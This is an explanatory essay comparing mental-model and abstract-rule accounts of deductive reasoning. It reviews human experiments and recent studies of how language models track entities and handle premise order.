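# Mental models and abstract rules in language models: what experiments can and cannot show

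## Two accounts of reasoning: models of situations and rules with variables

Deductive reasoning means drawing conclusions that must be true if the starting statements, or premises, are true. People who have never studied logic do it every day, and psychologists disagree about how. Some hold that a reasoner builds a representation of the situation the premises describe and reads the conclusion off it. Others hold that a reasoner applies general rules of inference, whose variables can stand for any content. For most of its history the dispute concerned only humans, but researchers now ask the same question about large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots. These models solve many reasoning problems, and experimenters can examine their internal workings and alter them in ways that no one can alter a human brain.

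A small problem shows what separates the two accounts. Someone describes a table:

- The knife is to the left of the plate.
- The plate is to the left of the cup.
- The spoon is in front of the cup.

Is the knife to the left or to the right of the spoon? One way to find out is to lay the objects out, on paper or in the head, as each sentence comes:

```
knife    plate    cup
                  spoon
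```

The knife is on the left and the spoon is on the right, so the answer is "left". No sentence mentioned the knife and the spoon together, but the layout gives their relation without any extra step.

It is also possible to get there without any layout, using two rules in which x, y and z stand for any objects at all:

- Rule 1: if x is left of y, and y is left of z, then x is left of z.
- Rule 2: if x is left of y, and z is in front of y, then x is left of z.

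If x is the knife, y is the plate and z is the cup, Rule 1 gives "the knife is left of the cup". If x is the knife, y is the cup and z is the spoon, Rule 2 then gives "the knife is left of the spoon". The answer is the same, but this time the reasoner has only turned sentences into other sentences.

### Situation models, mental models and world models

Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) write in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* that, until the early 1980s, many cognitive psychologists thought understanding a text meant building and storing a representation of the text itself. Two books published in 1983 changed their minds, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and one by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch. Van Dijk and Kintsch introduced the term "situation model" and, in a passage Gernsbacher quotes, defined it as the reader's representation of the events, actions and persons that a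 text is about. More fully, a situation model represents the particular entities, properties, relations and events that a text describes, rather than its wording.

Graesser and Zwaan describe two levels in Kintsch's account besides the situation model. The surface code is the exact wording, which readers mostly forget except for the latest clause. The textbase holds the stated propositions without their exact wording.

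The classic evidence comes from *Sentence memory* (Bransford, Barclay and Franks, 1972), in which people listened to sentences and later said which ones they recognised. In one sentence, three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath them. Listeners often wrongly recognised a version in which the fish swam beneath "it", meaning the log. They rarely made that mistake when the turtles had rested beside the log. Only one pronoun changed in each case, but a fish that swims beneath turtles on a log must also swim beneath the log, which doesn't follow if the turtles are beside it. Listeners therefore seem to have remembered the scene rather than the exact words. The finding may be less secure than its fame suggests. A 2025 Bulgarian replication by Rachev found no significant effect of this kind, although the database that lists the replication records its outcome as uninformative.

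Other experiments also suggest that readers build situation models. Zwaan and Radvansky describe one by Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem (1987), in which a character either put on or took off a sweatshirt before going jogging. Two sentences later, readers were slower to recognise the word "sweatshirt" if the character had taken it off, even though the word had appeared equally far back in the text. Readers do not build such models for every task, however. People who were proofreading did not draw inferences about a character's motives that ordinary readers drew. Zwaan and Radvansky also saw no strong evidence that readers keep track of spatial layout unless asked to. Events in a situation model can be connected along at least five dimensions (time, space, cause, motive and the characters involved), and a reader who follows one may neglect another.

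Johnson-Laird's theory of reasoning needs something more specific. A mental model, in his sense, represents one possibility, and its parts and relations mirror those of the situation, much as an architect's model mirrors a building. Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Mental models and human reasoning*, describes how reasoning with such models goes:

1. Build a model of the premises, from their meaning and from general knowledge.
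2. Find something that holds in the model and that no premise states outright. This is the tentative conclusion.
3. Search for a counterexample, meaning another model in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails.

In the problem above, the search finds nothing because only one left-to-right order fits the description. The search matters when more than one order fits. Suppose the knife is left of the plate and the cup is also left of the plate. A reasoner may first imagine the order knife, cup, plate and conclude that the knife is left of the cup. But the order cup, knife, plate also fits the premises. This second model refutes the conclusion, and the correct response is that the premises don't determine the order of the knife and the cup.

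Mental models need not be pictures. They can contain a symbol for "not", which no picture can show, and they have no fixed viewpoint. *What are mental models?*, a page by researchers who work on the theory, also says that a network cannot be a mental model, because networks, deep or shallow, cannot represent negation or disjunction and cannot be scanned for new relations. If that were right, it would rule out mental models in language models without any experiment. But it is an assertion about a format, and researchers can test whether a trained network can come to hold a structure with these properties.

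Zwaan and Radvansky use both "situation model" and "mental model" for representations of situations that language describes, and much of the literature uses the terms interchangeably. The distinction matters for questions about reasoning. A situation model is a running record of how things stand in a text, and a reader could keep a perfect record and still draw conclusions by applying rules to it. Johnson-Laird makes the stronger claim that inference itself consists of building models and checking conclusions against them, sometimes with several models for one set of premises. Evidence that a person or a program keeps track of where a cup is supports the claim that they keep such a record, but not Johnson-Laird's claim about inference.

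A world model is general knowledge of how a domain works, whereas a situation model represents a particular case. Knowing that cups fall when someone pushes them off a table belongs to a world model, and knowing that this cup is now on the floor belongs to a situation model. Psychologists have long made a similar distinction between a schema, which might represent a typical restaurant visit, and a situation model, which represents a particular visit. General knowledge helps to build the particular representation but cannot replace it, because a reader who knows how restaurants work still has to learn who ordered the soup.

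### Mental logic and what a variable must do

The rival account is mental logic, whose best-known modern defenders are Lance Rips, and Martin Braine with David O'Brien. *Deductive Reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 1999) summarises their shared view that reasoners extract the logical form of the premises and then use rules to derive a conclusion. *Predicting propositional logic inferences in text comprehension* (Lea, O'Brien and colleagues, 1990) tests a version of the theory on readers. This version consists of inference patterns and a routine for using them. Without some control over its use, a rule that joins any two statements with "and" would keep producing longer and longer statements.

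An abstract rule is an inference pattern stated with variables, so it applies whatever the content. The standard example is modus ponens, which lets a reasoner infer Q from "if P then Q" and P. Rips and Braine both borrow from natural deduction, a method in logic in which a reasoner can also suppose something for the sake of argument. For example, given the premises "if the kettle is on, the light is red" and "the light is not red", a reasoner can suppose that the kettle is on. Modus ponens then gives "the light is red", which contradicts the second premise, so the supposition must be false and the kettle is off. Theorists derive this inference in several steps, rather than stating it as a single rule, because the extra steps explain why people find it harder than modus ponens.

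These rules depend on variables, which are placeholders that the reasoner processes in the same way whichever item fills them. For Rules 1 and 2 to work, a variable must meet three requirements. First, it must accept any item, even a newly invented word. Second, it must keep the same value while the reasoner applies a rule. Rule 1 mentions y twice, and both mentions must refer to the same object. Otherwise, "the knife is left of the plate" and "the cup is left of the jug" would yield a conclusion about the knife and the jug. Third, the variable must be able to take a new value when the next step needs one. In the solution above, y stood for the plate in one step and the cup in the next, and a reasoner who could not make that change could not have completed the solution.

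Reasoning with a mental model of a layout requires some of the same abilities as applying rules with variables. The reasoner must be able to put any object in any place and keep track of where each one is, without confusing the knife's position with the cup's. This requires binding, which means linking an item to its role, place or property. Evidence that a system can bind arbitrary items to places is therefore not enough to show that it applies rules.

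### How the dispute went

By the mid-1970s most researchers assumed that people have a mental logic, an idea they owed largely to Jean Piaget, and were trying to work out its principles. In Peter Wason's selection task of 1966, however, intelligent adults regularly failed to turn over a card that could have refuted a simple "if … then" rule, yet many chose correctly when he replaced the letters and numbers with everyday content. This did not fit the idea of a mental logic, because rules that ignore content should work equally well with either. Johnson-Laird's 1983 book proposed mental models as the alternative, and Rips's *The Psychology of Proof* (1994) was the most thorough defence of mental logic.

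Johnson-Laird took part in this history and describes it as a move away from mental logic, but his objections to mental logic are still good. One is that reasoners must identify the logical form of sentences before they can apply any rule. *Deductive reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) illustrates this with two arguments. In the first, if a woman is in Brazil, she is not in Oslo. She is in Oslo, so it is reasonable to conclude that she is not in Brazil. Replacing "Oslo" with "Rio" keeps the grammar the same but makes the conclusion absurd, so a reasoner needs to know some geography to identify the logical form. At the time, no algorithm could extract that form from ordinary language, and Rips's computer program, PSYCOP, left the job to its users.

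"Left of" and "right of" also pose a problem for rules. Rule 1 and the matching rule for "right of" work for people seated along one side of a rectangular table. But the rule for "right of" fails when three people sit at equal distances around a small circular table. Matthew can be on Mark's right, and Mark on Luke's right, without Matthew being on Luke's right. At a bigger table, the inference may hold for four people but not five, or for five but not six. A rule theorist therefore needs a separate rule for each arrangement, while someone who builds a model can place the people in it and check who is on whose right.

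Many of the experiments test which problems people find hard, because the two accounts predict different answers. If people construct proofs, difficulty should grow with the number of steps, whereas if they build models, it should grow with the number of possibilities they have to keep in mind. Johnson-Laird describes a pair of problems much like the one about the knife and the spoon, but with five objects. In the first, the premises put A to the left of B and B to the left of C, with D in front of A and E in front of C. People have to work out how D and E are related. In the second, E is in front of B instead, which removes the need for one of the inferences, so the problem should be easier if people use a mental logic. People did about equally well on both. They did much worse when a description fitted two different layouts, even where the proof was shorter. The first result would not prove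 much alone, but the second is harder for a rule theorist to explain.

Statements with "or" gave a similar result. "A or B, but not both" leaves two possibilities open, while "A or B, or both" leaves three. Johnson-Laird reports a study that asked people to combine two such statements. About 75% of Princeton students drew an accurate conclusion from the "not both" pair, which leaves two possibilities, but fewer than 30% did from the "or both" pair, which leaves five. Among the general public, accuracy fell from just over 20% to under 5%. Rips's and Braine's theories have no rule for "or, but not both", so the statement must first be paraphrased, and the easier problem needs the longer proof. Johnson-Laird concedes that Rips and Braine could add a rule, but their theories would still not predict that people find it easier to use than the rule for "or both". He also cites illusory inferences,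 which are wrong conclusions that most people accept and that his theory predicted in advance.

The case for mental logic rests on different facts. In *A Logical Design for the Mind?* (1996), a review of Rips's book, Cosmides and Tooby point out that people can judge whether modus ponens is sound for an unlimited set of sentences in place of A and B. They argue that this alone implies people can operate on propositions at an extremely abstract level. People everywhere also reason from suppositions, as in natural deduction. The review endorses Rips's complaint that the model theory is "inexplicit in ways that make it difficult to understand" where its predictions come from. On this view, the theory relies too much on general knowledge, which nobody has specified.

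To explain why people make so many errors, Rips had to assume that rules are randomly unavailable. He estimated that the rule that joins two statements with "and" is always available, while the rule that goes from "A" to "A or B" is unavailable more than 80% of the time. Cosmides and Tooby found this design strange, because a chain of more than two or three steps would soon fail, yet people parse grammar, which takes at least as many steps, with almost no errors. Johnson-Laird relies less on chance to explain the trouble with the "or" rule, arguing that people balk at going from "Ann is here" to "Ann is here or Ben is here" because the conclusion is less informative than what they already knew.

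Cosmides and Tooby proposed that people reason with specialised procedures for particular kinds of content, such as social exchange, alongside some logical rules. Other psychologists treat probability as the basis of reasoning, an approach its supporters call the "new paradigm" (Johnson-Laird, 2015). *Logical reasoning* argues that psychologists have wrongly equated mental logic with a set of inference rules, when most logicians take a broader view of what logic is about. In the standard account, which goes back to Alfred Tarski, a conclusion follows if it holds in every model of the premises, and for simple logics, rules and models provably allow exactly the same inferences. The rule and model theories therefore disagree about the procedure people use to reason, not about whether to accept logic.

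### Right answers from neither

The problem about the table can also be solved by a shortcut, a procedure that gives right answers by using a regularity of the test, without representing the situation or applying a rule such as Rule 1. The sentences name the knife first and the spoon last, so someone who always answered "whatever comes first in the text is further left" would be right. This shortcut would fail if the description began at the other end ("the cup is to the right of the plate"), but a test that never included such descriptions would not detect the shortcut.

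One theory in the psychology of reasoning is that people solve a problem by recalling a similar one. Johnson-Laird groups it with other theories based on factual knowledge, and objects that people can reason about things they know nothing about. Someone who doesn't know what atonality is can still conclude, from "if it's atonal then it's nondeterministic" and "it's atonal", that it's nondeterministic. This objection is weaker for language models, because they are trained on more text than any person could read in a lifetime, and it is hard to be sure that a problem is new to them.

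### Language models and how researchers examine them

In *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*, McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2020) applied psychologists' notion of a situation to language models. They argue that what people understand is situations, meaning collections of entities, their properties and relations, and the ways these change. To understand a situation is to construct a representation of it, which may be incomplete or wrong. In their two-sentence example, a man spreads jam on bread, and the knife turns out to have been dipped in poison. A reader sees at once that the bread is now dangerous, though neither sentence mentions poisoned bread, and a silent film could convey the same thing. If understanding means constructing such a representation, fluent text is poor evidence of it, and we should ask whether a language model represents the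 knife, the bread and what has happened to them.

Predicting words can depend on the situation they describe. In another example from McClelland and colleagues, John puts beer in a cooler and goes to play volleyball. If someone takes out the beer while he is away, he will come back to find it gone, but if someone takes out the ice, he will find the beer warm. McClelland and colleagues nevertheless doubted that training on text alone would be enough, and wanted future systems to learn from vision and action too. They were considering models such as GPT-3, which are now several generations old. Their standard for understanding does not depend on whether they were right to doubt text-only training.

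A neural network has no explicit symbols or rules, only patterns of numbers and the connection weights that turn one pattern into another. Critics have long blamed this for the failure of networks to generalise beyond their training data. McClelland and colleagues replied that the most successful language models had been designed without such structure. A network might still learn something that works like a rule with variables, and researchers have to examine its internal workings to find out.

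A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts its connection weights so that it predicts them better. The model computes in layers, each of which revises the results of the previous one. Its activations are the numbers it computes at each layer and token position while processing a text. Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head compares a query with the other tokens in view, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in the content of those tokens in these proportions. In "John hit the ball with the bat", this allows information from "hit" to determine which kind of bat is meant.

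A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a network's activations, such as where a cup is. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the network into another and check whether the output changes as they predicted. In ablation, they disable part of the network to see which abilities suffer. Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

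## Why correct answers cannot separate the two accounts

Two people can get every answer right on a logic test, one by checking possibilities and the other by applying rules, and their answers won't show who used which method. A longer test wouldn't help, because for the simplest logics the two methods provably accept the same inferences. Evidence about the method has to come from how much work the reasoning takes, the mistakes people make, or the reasoner's internal workings.

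### Truth tables and derivations

Propositional logic deals with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". Take two premises:

- There is tea or there is coffee, or both.
- If there is tea, there is coffee.

It follows that there is coffee. You can check this with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. Logicians count an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

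| Tea | Coffee | Tea or coffee | If tea, then coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | true |

Both premises are true only in the first and third rows. There is coffee in both of them, so the conclusion follows.

The other way is to derive the conclusion. By the first premise, there is tea, coffee or both. If there is tea, coffee follows by modus ponens. If there is coffee, there is nothing left to derive. So there is coffee in either case.

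Two theorems guarantee that the methods agree. Soundness means that whatever the rules derive is true in every row where the premises are true. It holds because no single rule leads from true statements to a false one, so a chain of rules can't either. Completeness means that the rules can derive whatever is true in all those rows. One proof of completeness turns the table into a derivation. It treats each row as a supposition, drops the rows that contradict a premise, derives the conclusion from each of the others, and combines the results by reasoning from cases, as in the tea example.

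The methods can still require very different amounts of work. If the first of twenty statements is true and each implies the next, nineteen uses of modus ponens reach the last one, while the truth table has 1,048,576 rows. In Johnson-Laird's theory, people represent only the possibilities that the premises leave open, rather than filling in the whole table. Here there is just one, in which all twenty statements are true. But a reasoner with limited time and memory will slow down or make mistakes in different places depending on the method, and experimenters can look for those places.

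### Anderson's mimicry argument

Measures of processing effort, such as reaction times, may not separate the two accounts either. In the 1970s, psychologists debated whether people store visual images in a picture-like format or as abstract propositions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that experimenters could not decide between the two formats from behaviour, even with reaction times. An experiment tests a representation only together with the processes that use it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

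The proof breaks any theory into three processes. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus into an internal representation, transformation (T) turns one representation into another, and decoding (D) turns a representation into a response. Now choose a different format, and let f translate the old format into the new one and f⁻¹ translate back. The rival theory can use these processes:

- T\* = translate back with f⁻¹, apply T, translate forward with f
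- D\* = translate back with f⁻¹, apply D

For every step from representation I to representation J in the first theory, the rival theory has a step from f(I) to f(J), where f translates the first theory's representations into the rival's. Both theories predict the same response. The steps also come in the same order, so the rival can predict the same timing if each of its steps takes as long as the corresponding step in the first theory.

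In Anderson's example, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. On a picture theory, the reasoner represents the letter as a grid of dots, turns it by a small angle at a time until it is upright, and compares it with a stored letter. On a propositional theory, the reasoner represents the letter as a list of statements about its lines and their angles, and changes the angles by a small amount at a time. On both theories, a letter with more tilt takes longer. Similarly, a list of statements could replace the layout of the table setting in the previous section, with a rule for everything that someone could read off the layout.

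Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. One fallacy he listed is the assumption that an invertible translation connects the states of rival theories. This objection matters for layouts because "The knife is left of the plate" and "the plate is right of the knife" produce the same layout, so nobody could recover the original sentence from the layout alone. Anderson's proof covers only mimics that keep every distinction the original makes. A reasoner who stores only layouts cannot mimic one who remembers the sentences, although the reverse is possible.

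Limits on time narrow the choice further. As written, T\* does three jobs while the original does one, so Anderson had to assume that the mimic could work faster. He admitted that knowledge of the physical machinery might rule this out, but in 1978 psychologists didn't know enough about the brain to say. A language model's machinery is known exactly. The model computes a fixed number of layers for each token, and a procedure that translates back and forth at every step may not fit into them. Limits on memory have a similar effect, because two formats that hold the same information may need different amounts of space, and then errors should begin at different points. Such limits count as evidence only if theorists state them before they see the results, because otherwise either theory can be adjusted to fit almost any result.

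Anderson also considered simplicity and efficiency. Simplicity favors a single abstract code, but efficiency favors several. Well-designed computer systems keep separate formats for images, word strings and symbolic structures because each makes common operations efficient. He thought that only decisive physiological data could establish the format, and that anyone was unlikely to get them. He preferred to build a theory that fitted the data. Other theories might be equivalent to it, but they would also be wrong if it proved wrong.

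### One layout or two

Ruth Byrne and Johnson-Laird looked for problems on which models and rules would have opposite costs. Their 1989 study became the standard test of the two accounts in spatial reasoning, and Johnson-Laird (1988), in *Reasoning by rule or model?*, sets out the design. In the simplest kind of problem, a jug is right of a cup and a plate is left of the cup. A knife lies in front of the plate and a fork in front of the jug. How is the knife related to the fork? Only one layout fits:

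```
plate   cup   jug
knife         fork
```

For the second kind of problem, the plate is left of the jug, with no word on how it relates to the cup. Two layouts fit, and the knife is left of the fork in both:

```
plate   cup   jug        cup   plate   jug
knife         fork             knife   fork
```

The third kind differs from the second only in that the fork lies in front of the cup. The two layouts now disagree, so nothing follows about the knife and the fork:

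```
plate   cup    jug       cup    plate   jug
knife   fork             fork   knife
```

A rule for the first two kinds might be that if x is left of y, w is in front of x, and z is in front of y, then w is left of z. To apply it, the reasoner needs to know that the plate is left of the jug. In the two-layout problem a premise gives this relation, but in the one-layout problem the reasoner must first derive it. The one-layout problem should therefore be harder for people who use rules but easier for people who build layouts.

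Eighteen adults each attempted four problems of each kind. They were right on 70% of the one-layout problems, 46% of the two-layout problems with an answer, and 8% of those with no answer. The model theory predicts this order.

Rips objected in 1994 that the two-layout problems contained an irrelevant premise, the position of the jug relative to the cup, which might complicate the search for a derivation. Schaeken, Girotto and Johnson-Laird (1998) responded in *The Effect of an Irrelevant Premise on Temporal and Spatial Reasoning* by varying the irrelevant premise separately from the number of layouts. The results again favoured the model theory, and two-layout problems were harder even when every premise was relevant.

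That deals with Rips's point, but Van der Henst (2002), in *Mental Model Theory versus the Inference Rule Approach in relational reasoning*, raised a better one. The prediction for rules assumes that people go straight to the shortest derivation. Someone reading the premises doesn't yet know which relations will matter, and might try to work out all of them. Van der Henst gives a derivation of this kind for each problem, and both take seven steps:

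| Step | One layout | Two layouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cup left of jug | cup left of jug |
| 2 | plate left of jug | cup left of plate, or plate left of cup |
| 3 | knife left of jug | cup left of knife, or knife left of cup |
| 4 | plate left of fork | cup left of fork |
| 5 | knife left of cup | knife left of jug |
| 6 | cup left of fork | plate left of fork |
| 7 | knife left of fork | knife left of fork |

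The second derivation includes two "or" statements, which take up more memory, so this rule user would also find the two-layout problem harder. And a model builder who ignored the useless sentence would need only one layout for that problem. Byrne and Johnson-Laird had assumed that rule users would ignore the sentence and model builders would not. Their result is evidence against the claim that people use rules with perfect economy, but not against rule theories in general. Johnson-Laird had conceded that some rule theory might fit the data, since systems of rules can in principle compute anything a computer can. He objected that nobody had a workable one, while his own theory would be easy to refute if it were wrong.

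Errors can be more informative than the overall score. Schaeken, Breugelmans and Janssens (2014), in *Spatial Reasoning*, divided 48 psychology students into three groups. An instructor showed one group how to draw every layout that fits a description, showed another how to apply the rule that "left of" is transitive (Rule 1 in the previous section), and gave the third no training.

| Training | One layout | Two layouts, same answer | Two layouts, no answer |
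|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 58% | 54% |
| Drawing layouts | 94% | 83% | 77% |
| Applying the rule | 88% | 48% | 75% |

Overall, the students trained on the rule scored about 70%, close to the 67% of those with no training. But they did clearly better on problems with no answer and, if anything, worse on two-layout problems that had an answer, although that drop was not statistically significant. Schaeken and colleagues suggest that these students noticed that the rule didn't apply and concluded that nothing followed. If so, their mistakes are evidence that they used the rule, and we could not tell this from the overall score alone.

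Other results are hard to explain just by counting layouts. Children aged nine and eleven, choosing from four possible answers, did equally well on one-layout and two-layout problems (69% on each). They may have built only one layout, since either gives the right answer. Rauh, Hagen and colleagues (2005) found in *Preferred and Alternative Mental Models in Spatial Reasoning* that people build just one, preferred layout when several fit. But this doesn't clearly explain why adults find the two-layout problems so much harder. Van der Henst's *The mental model theory of spatial reasoning re-examined* (1999) also found that a two-layout problem was easier when the sentence responsible for the ambiguity came last instead of first.

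### Language models and the order of premises

A search in December 2026 found no study that had given language models these matched problems. Such a study would need to vary the wording carefully, because a model using the order-of-mention shortcut from the previous section would score 100% on the answerable examples above.

*RECOGLAB* (Liu, Prior and colleagues, 2025) is a framework for testing whether language models show effects known from human relational reasoning. *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models* (Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer, 2026) tested four systems on several thousand problems, including some with made-up words and irrelevant premises. The systems did well and could handle premises in random order. This makes some shortcuts unlikely, such as relying on familiar words or the order of mention, but a system could do equally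 well using either mental models or abstract rules.

Earlier language models were much more sensitive to order. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) found in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that accuracy was highest when the premises came in the order the solution uses them, and could fall by more than 30% when the model had to go back and forth between them. This pattern doesn't favour either account, because disordered premises make both methods harder. Someone building a layout has to remember a sentence about two objects they can't place yet, and someone constructing a proof has to search for the premise required for the next step.

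A language model can answer a problem correctly even if its activations depend on the order of the problem's lines, so giving the same answer in every order doesn't show that it represents the problem the same way each time. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested 16 small language models. A problem might list F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 among irrelevant lines and ask for G(F(3)). Tao shuffled the lines and compared the average activations for different orders, relative to how much activations varied among problems in the same order. The more accurate models separated the orders more. The rank correlation between accuracy and separation was 0.86 in one two-step setting and 0.62 with three steps, though the three-step correlation was no longer significant after Tao controlled for model size. The measure may partly reflect where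 lines appear in the text, so a model could hold an order-free representation alongside a record of the wording. Networks can also reach equal accuracy by different mechanisms.

### Cases that blur the distinction

It is easy to tell a model from a rule with plates and jugs, but harder with a geometry diagram. To prove that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees, a geometer draws one triangle and a line through its top corner parallel to the base. The drawn triangle has particular angles, say 50, 60 and 70 degrees, but the proof doesn't depend on them, so it holds for all triangles. The drawing has the structure of a triangle, as a model should, but any other triangle could replace it, just as a variable can take different values. Johnson-Laird's theory relies on the same device. In an example from *How to eliminate illusions in quantified reasoning*, people reason about all the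 sonatas in a set by imagining a small, arbitrary number of them. Finding a particular example inside a reasoner is therefore not enough to establish how general the reasoning is. An experimenter would have to change the example's incidental features and see whether the conclusion changes.

Negation causes a different problem. In the journal *Cognition*, Johnson-Laird (1999) writes three possibilities like this, with ¬ for "not":

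```
 A    B   ¬C
¬A    B   ¬C
¬A   ¬B    C
```

Each line could just as well be a sentence or a row of a truth table. In his 1988 paper, a vertical bar between some artists and some beekeepers means that none of them are related. Nothing in the scene corresponds to the bar, so it's hard to see how this part of the model mirrors the situation. The remaining distinctive claims are that the reasoner keeps a separate representation for each possibility and that each one adds to the difficulty.

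Rules can also look like models while someone is using them. From "all artists keep bees" and "Ann is an artist", a rule user puts Ann in place of the variable and concludes that Ann keeps bees. At that moment, the reasoner has a representation of Ann and her bees. Johnson-Laird explains that in rule theories, even a reasoner drawing a conclusion about everybody replaces the variables with hypothetical individuals, reasons about them, and restores the generality at the end.

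Both accounts involve reasoning about individuals, so another experiment again compared the difficulty of problems. Eleven adults had to say what follows when no artist is related to any beekeeper and every beekeeper is related to every chemist. One model is enough to see that no artist is related to any chemist, and people were right on 77% of such problems. When every beekeeper is related to only some of the chemists, the reasoner needs several models, and people were right on 23%. In standard logic, the proofs for the two kinds of problem have the same number of steps. This is a cleaner comparison than the one with the cups and jugs, but the sample was tiny. Also, no psychological rule theory of the time covered such problems, so the proofs of equal length use logicians' rules, which may not be the ones people use.

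### What each account predicts

The table gives the predictions for a reasoner who draws conclusions from a situation model, one who uses rules with variables, and one who relies on a shortcut. In each row, one feature of the problem changes and the others stay the same. The predictions in the rule column are for a reasoner who derives only what the question requires; Van der Henst's more thorough rule user would do worse in the first row too. "New names" means names without associations, because changing the subject matter can have its own effects. Distance is how far apart two items are in an order. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports that language models do better with greater distance on some tests and worse on others.

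| Change to the problem | Situation model | Rule | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| More possibilities | Harder | No change | No change, unless the cue it relies on also changes |
| Longer derivation | Little change | Harder with each step | No change, unless the cue also changes |
| New names for the items | No change | No change | Fails if the cue was a familiar word |
| New order of premises | Harder if a sentence mentions only items that have no place yet | Same steps, but a longer search for the next premise | Fails if the cue was the order of mention |
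| Greater distance between the items | Easier, because the positions are easier to tell apart | Harder, because the derivation is longer | Easier if the cue identifies only the ends of the order, since the most distant pairs include them |

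## Tests with stories, spatial layouts and machines

A reasoner who draws conclusions from a layout must have one and update it when the text changes the scene. Before asking whether language models reason this way, we can ask whether they keep track of a described situation at all. Most tests of this are behavioural. An experimenter describes some boxes, a room or a machine, often says that something has moved, and asks about the current state. The evidence is the model's answer, or the probabilities it assigns to several possible answers.

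### What is in the box?

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, set the pattern for much of this work. Entity tracking means keeping account of where things are and what state they are in as a text changes them. In their task, a text lists the contents of seven numbered boxes and then describes between one and twelve operations on them. At the end, the language model has to state what each box contains. Here is a shorter problem of the same kind:

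- Box 1 contains the coin, Box 2 the lamp and the rope, and Box 3 the shoe.
- Move the rope from Box 2 to Box 1.
- Remove the shoe from Box 3.
- Put the bell into Box 2.

Box 1 now holds the coin and the rope, Box 2 holds the lamp and the bell, and Box 3 is empty.

With seven boxes, many operations leave a given box alone, and a model can answer correctly about an untouched box by copying its original contents. In Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal's *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), Llama 7B, a small model from Meta, was right about 97.9% of the boxes that no operation had touched, but only 4.3% of the boxes that had changed. Its overall score of 28.7% suggests a modest ability to keep track of things, when it had almost none. Kim and colleagues therefore score boxes separately by how many operations affected them, and compare each model with random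 guesses drawn from the objects that the text has mentioned with the box. On changed boxes, Llama 7B did no better than the guesses.

Kim and Schuster found that GPT-3.5 could keep track of boxes whose contents changed, while GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 could not. They suspected that the difference came from GPT-3.5's training on large amounts of code. This was a reasonable guess, because the variables in a program keep taking new values, and predicting the next line often depends on knowing the current ones. But OpenAI had published too little about the training for anyone to be sure.

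Kim and colleagues later tested the idea on models whose developers had been more open, comparing each with a version further trained on code. Training on code clearly helped the Llama 2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters (connection weights) and DeepSeek's model with 7 billion. It helped the smallest Llama 2 model and Google's Gemma much less. Extra training on mathematics didn't help consistently, though some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets. The best system, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama further trained to follow instructions, got 64.9% of changed boxes right.

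These models are now several generations old, and even at the time such networks could learn part of the task. Kim and Schuster trained T5, a model that had learned mainly from ordinary text, on the task itself. It then correctly identified what was in some boxes whose contents had changed, even when the objects were new to it or the series of operations was longer than in training.

To say correctly what is in a box whose contents have changed, a language model has to combine several sentences, which rules out simple copying. The model could update a record of each box as it reads, or it could wait for the question and then work out the contents of Box 2 from every earlier mention of it. Correct answers don't show which procedure it used, so Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, look inside the networks to find out how they carry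 out operations such as "put" and "remove".

### Where is the postcard?

The boxes task reads more like a computer program than a story, and most people would want pen and paper for it. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) suspected that earlier models had failed because of the task, not because they couldn't track entities. They wrote templates for short stories about someone tidying a room, and a program filled in the names, objects and places at random. In one story, Anna puts a postcard in a box and notices a scarf in a basket. She moves the scarf to a drawer, finds a watch there, and puts the watch in the box. The reader then has to say where the postcard is.

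The stories come at five levels of complexity. At level 1, a single object goes into one place, and at level 2 it then moves to another. Level 3 has two objects and three places. Level 4, which includes Anna's story, has three objects whose moves interleave across three places, and level 5 has four objects and four places.

Forty-eight English speakers read stories from levels 1 to 4. Drożdż and Heilbron left out level 5 because level 4 had already strained people in a pilot. Participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. For half the stories they typed the place, and for the rest they chose between two options.

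| Answer | Level 1 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 87.2% | 65.0% | 75.3% |
| Chosen from two | 89.0% | 76.0% | 79.3% |

These figures slightly overstate how well people did, because they leave out anyone who scored below 50% on a task (seven people for typed answers, five for choices).

More complex stories are also longer, so people might have forgotten what they read near the beginning. To check this, Drożdż and Heilbron asked about different objects in stories of the same complexity. How recently the object had appeared made no significant difference, and the effect of complexity remained. People seem to have struggled with the number of things to keep track of rather than the length of the text.

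That fits the idea of a situation model with limited capacity, but it doesn't favour reasoning with mental models over reasoning with rules. Each story describes only one possibility. Someone who used the rule "if a person moves x from one place to another, x is in the second place" would also have more to remember in a more complex story.

Drożdż and Heilbron tested language models on the same stories. For the version with two options, they compared the probabilities of two continuations, one in which the character later picks up the object from the right place and one in which she picks it up from a wrong place. Guessing would give 50%. The accuracy of Pythia, a family of open models in eight sizes, rose steadily from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. The smallest model that had done well on the boxes task was more than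 ten times that size.

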